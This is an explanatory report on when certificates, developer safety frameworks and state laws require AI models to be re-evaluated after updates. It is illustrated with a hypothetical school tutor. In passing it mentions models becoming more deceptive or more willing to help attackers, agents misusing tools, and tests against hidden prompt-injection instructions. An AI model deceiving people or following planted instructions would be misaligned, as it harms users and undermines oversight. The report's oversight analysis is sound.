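Some certificates are specifically for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers an organisation's *management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, but the standard sets no pass mark for a model's answers.

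Clause 8 of the standard requires the organisation to control planned changes and to repeat its AI risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. A similar rule applies to its assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society. The organisation has to judge which changes are significant, but it would be hard to argue that replacing the model behind a product is a minor change.

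A model swap should therefore trigger an internal assessment, but the certificate stays valid and no outsider has to test the new model first. Certificates normally last three years, with an audit each year. If Ada's maker held one and swapped models in January, an auditor who came in October could ask for the records of that decision. If there were none, the auditor could require the firm to correct its procedures, but pupils would already have been using the new model for nine months.

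Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and has released many models since then. The certificate is not a test result for any of those models.

ISO sells copies of the standard but does not certify anyone. The bodies that issue these certificates earn fees from the organisations they audit, which can choose a different auditor next time. Accreditation bodies supervise the auditors to limit this conflict of interest. But an auditor still has little commercial reason to tell a client that its certificate is weak evidence about its product, and the client's marketing staff have even less reason to say so.

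### AIUC-1: repeated tests of AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched this standard for AI agents in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. A certificate lasts a year, and outside testers must examine the agent at least every three months. Their tests include attempts to make the agent produce harmful answers, invent facts or misuse its tools.

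Under the standard, a company must document which changes to its AI system need formal approval and name someone responsible for each. It must also test those changes internally before releasing them. A model swap clearly belongs on that list, and if the company has included it, the swap triggers internal tests and a recorded approval. The next scheduled round of outside tests then covers the new model.

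The interval matters because a company can change models more often than once a quarter. Suppose Ada's maker adopts a new model at the start of every month, and outside testers come at the end of every third month. They would examine four of the year's twelve models. Only the firm itself would test the other eight, although the certificate would be valid all year. Outside testing after each model change would cover all twelve, but would require three times as many outside tests.

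AIUC also sells insurance against failures by AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the standard it wrote. That interest can help buyers, because an insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes harm has a reason to want demanding tests. An auditor paid only for its time may lack that reason. But AIUC also gains when more companies seek certificates and buy cover, and it can protect itself through higher premiums or exclusions instead of stricter tests. A school considering an insured version of Ada should ask to see the policy and check whether the insurer would still pay if the firm had changed models the day after the last outside test.

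## When AI developers re-evaluate their own models

The outside tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate examine a finished agent. The developer of the agent's model follows its own rules about when to test the model again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish these rules in a *safety framework*, a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These frameworks don't cover most of what a school would want to know about Ada, but they determine which releases the developer examines most thoroughly.

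### Anthropic's fourfold rule and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained an unusually precise trigger. Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. It carried out another if the newer model was "notably more capable", which meant that either

- its results on automated tests in risky subjects reflected at least four times as much *effective compute*; or
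- six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles the computation and makes its methods 1.8 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of

2 × 1.8 = 3.6

which is below four. In that case "no further testing is necessary", according to the policy, although the executive responsible for it could still ask for more. A second update of the same size would bring the total to about 13 times the original and trigger an assessment, because the comparison was always with the last model that Anthropic had fully assessed.

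Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good measure of what fine-tuning added. The six-month condition would often have applied before the compute condition. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months. Neither condition concerned a model's tendencies, so a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable would not have met the compute condition.

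Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this trigger on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on *Risk Reports* instead. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. Each report describes the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in use, and why Anthropic considers the remaining risks justified.

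A model released between reports needs a separate risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. A Risk Report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A model released just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in one, though it would normally have a system card in the meantime.

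Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new policy is designed around flexibility and that the change broke promises people had relied on. Losing the fourfold rule matters less than it seems, because outsiders could not directly measure effective compute, but they could count six months from a published assessment. They can now check whether a Risk Report is late, but not whether Anthropic was right to treat a new model as only slightly more capable.

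### OpenAI: new and updated deployments

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a judgement about each deployment. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards do not address. The examples include

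- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it;
- a minor update or smaller derived model that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

The third example means that a change to the system can require new work even if the weights stay the same. But OpenAI measures dangerous abilities using the most powerful settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, rather than the product customers get, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract. That version may need separate training. A separate Safeguards Report then covers whether the protections around the actual deployment are good enough.

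This division makes some evidence easier to reuse. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or safeguard tests, because they share protections with earlier ones. It also ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the "High" level of danger, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This rule is sensible for biological weapons, since compressing a model is unlikely to teach it new laboratory skills, but it is less helpful for Ada because fine-tuning can weaken refusals without adding ability.

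OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it gives little indication of how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

The framework is also due to change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework is in preparation. It is less clear who will apply it. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the responsible team in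 July, which OpenAI disputes.

### Google DeepMind: material gains in capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats versions that come mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, much as the European Commission does. The company carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new model outside Google, with a possible exception for small, low-risk trials. It assesses a later version in full only if

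1. the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better; and
2. Google DeepMind believes that this gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

After a round of further training, the developer runs a check that is quicker than a full assessment. The check draws on the model's size, origin and general test scores, and may include light versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer compares the model with the last version that had a full assessment, as under the FDA's rule for software changes.

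The full tests also give the model tools and extra computation, to estimate what people could build with it. If the model reaches a dangerous level, the company also assesses the safeguards for its release. But both conditions for a new capability assessment concern gains in ability, so a version that had become more willing to help an attacker, but no more able to, would not meet them. Monitoring after release might reveal the problem, and the company may then update its assessment of the safeguards.

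*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes several of the latest changes but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The same criticism largely applies to the other two companies.

| Developer | What it tests | What triggers a new evaluation | When earlier results can stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models' abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in use | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | When Anthropic can justify analysing similar models together |
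| OpenAI | Abilities of a model that rarely refuses; safeguards for the deployment separately | A deployment that could plausibly reach a danger level not already addressed | For minor updates and derived models without a significant gain; for shared safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Abilities of the model with likely tools; safeguards if it reaches a danger level | First release of a new model, or a later gain that undermines the earlier reasoning | Until a version makes such a gain |

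None of these three policies now uses a fixed increase in training computation as a trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what more specific rules could look like. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after every phase of further training, and before giving the model new tools. It runs a full assessment before release, after any material change in abilities, tendencies or configuration, and generally every six months for the most capable models. METR drew heavily on the EU's Code of Practice and does not present the framework as an ideal. But under such rules, an outsider who knew when a model gained web access would know that a test was due.

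### Three releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It was better than GPT-4o at programming and following instructions, and could take in far longer documents. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish a card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards are the industry's main way to show what safety testing a company has done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a system card more important.

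OpenAI's reason is compatible with the framework it published the next day, which commits it to public results only for "major deployments", a term the framework does not define. But the reason does not resolve the critics' objection, because a system card also reports ordinary safety tests, such as whether a model resists jailbreaks. Those results matter to customers even if the model is far from being able to help build a weapon. SplxAI, a company that sells security tests for AI, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its task and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o. A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it published its own scores for harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements and conflicting instructions on a new web page.

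Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4. It stated that the new model met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment, but tested it anyway and published the results in an addendum to Opus 4's system card. The share of prohibited requests handled harmlessly rose from about 97.3% with Opus 4 to 98.8% with Opus 4.1. Anthropic also repeated some tests for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour. It kept the model under the same class of protections as Opus 4, which include filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

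Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5, with a full system card of about 200 pages. Anthropic repeated its tests of refusals, behaviour and dangerous abilities. It also measured how well the model resisted hidden instructions in websites and files, with and without some of its product safeguards.

| Release | Tests the developer repeated | What it carried over | Did it test deployed safeguards? |
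|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary safety tests, with results a month after release | Not disclosed at release | Not shown by the published scores |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Refusals, behaviour and some dangerous abilities | The class of protections from Opus 4 | Mostly relied on earlier work |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A full set of tests | The same class of protections | Yes, against hidden instructions |

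The two Claude releases came under the same version of Anthropic's policy, and each followed its predecessor by less than three months. Much of the difference between their reports therefore came from the company's choice. Even a developer that repeats every old test may need new ones. Opus 4.6 did so well on many of the automated tests of dangerous abilities that they could no longer show it was below the danger level, and Anthropic relied partly on a small survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

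### California's SB 53

California has legally required some of this reporting since 1 January 2026. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The report must state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A *large* developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates, must add summaries of

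- its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took under its safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

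The count of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update can turn an existing model into a frontier model, much as further training can push a model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 would not be enough under this law, which defines "frontier" by the number of operations. OpenAI has not disclosed that number for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have covered it.

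The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic report but does not need a framework, so it need not explain its decision. The law also refers to a modified version of the model, so it is doubtful whether a new system prompt or a weaker filter would count.

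Google DeepMind's two conditions in effect define substantial modification. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense. OpenAI also wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to address both Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice.

In that document, OpenAI repeats several of the Code's reasons for updating a report on a model, but only for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. It does not explain in either passage when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report in California, although state law requires it to.

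California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Whether a developer has failed to do so can depend on the framework's wording, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for hacking ability. At that level, its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

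The framework gives both sides some support. It lists the safeguards as an unconditional requirement, but the neighbouring risk description refers to hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write vaguer ones. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

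### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, but like SB 53 it doesn't define "substantially modified".

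New York's rules differ from California's mostly in supervision. Developers must report a serious safety incident to New York within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and this office could clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

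The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition. The final law, like California's, mainly requires companies to disclose and follow their own procedures. Neither state specifies which tests a developer must repeat after modifying a model.

### Dated versions and automatic aliases

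These laws place no duty on a business like Ada's maker. It must decide for itself when to test again, though its supplier controls part of the timetable.

The firm can usually choose between a dated snapshot and an *alias*, a general name that the supplier can point to a newer version. OpenAI advises customers to use snapshots in finished products so that behaviour stays consistent. Google offers names ending in "latest", which it switches to a new version after two weeks' notice by email. If Ada uses an alias, its underlying model could change without the firm changing its own code.

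Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud have a clearer choice. For many models, they can let Microsoft move them to each new default version, move only when the old version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, their service stops working on the day the old model retires. That may be the safest setting for a medical device, whose maker would rather have no answer than one from an untested model, but it could interrupt a tutoring service in the middle of a lesson.

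### When a supplier retires a model

A snapshot only postpones the decision, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. On the day it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI told developers that it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview on 14 July 2025, three months later. It recommended replacing it with GPT-4.1, which it said performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

GPT-4.5 had a system card, but GPT-4.1, the recommended replacement, did not. A firm that had read the GPT-4.5 card and built its own tests around it had to stop using GPT-4.5 within 91 days. For the first month, it had no safety results from OpenAI for GPT-4.1. Switching to another supplier would also have meant changing models.

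Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Suppose Ada's maker needs three weeks to adapt its prompts to the replacement, and an outside assessor then needs 20 working days, or four weeks, to test the result. That leaves

60 − 21 − 28 = 11 days

to correct any faults and test the corrections. If the assessor finds that Ada now handles bullying badly, the firm may have to choose between launching a version with a known fault and switching Ada off. It could avoid this by testing a possible replacement before any notice arrives.

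In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to investigate an old model later, but it does not entitle customers to keep using one, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

### What suppliers tell customers to test

Suppliers' advice on testing is sound but general. OpenAI recommends building evaluations of an application's own prompts and rerunning them when the model version changes. Anthropic recommends testing newer models well before the old one is retired. Their migration guides concentrate on whether the software will still work, covering changed settings, prompt adjustments and the new model's cost.

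Ada's maker would have to take its list of safety tests from its own safety case.

Some technical changes in the guides also affect safety. With Claude 4, Anthropic introduced a separate signal for when the model declines to answer for safety reasons, and told developers to make their software handle it. An AI tutor that ignored the signal might show a blank screen to a child who had just described being hurt. Anthropic's own tests would record a refusal, and only a test of the whole tutoring system would reveal the blank screen.
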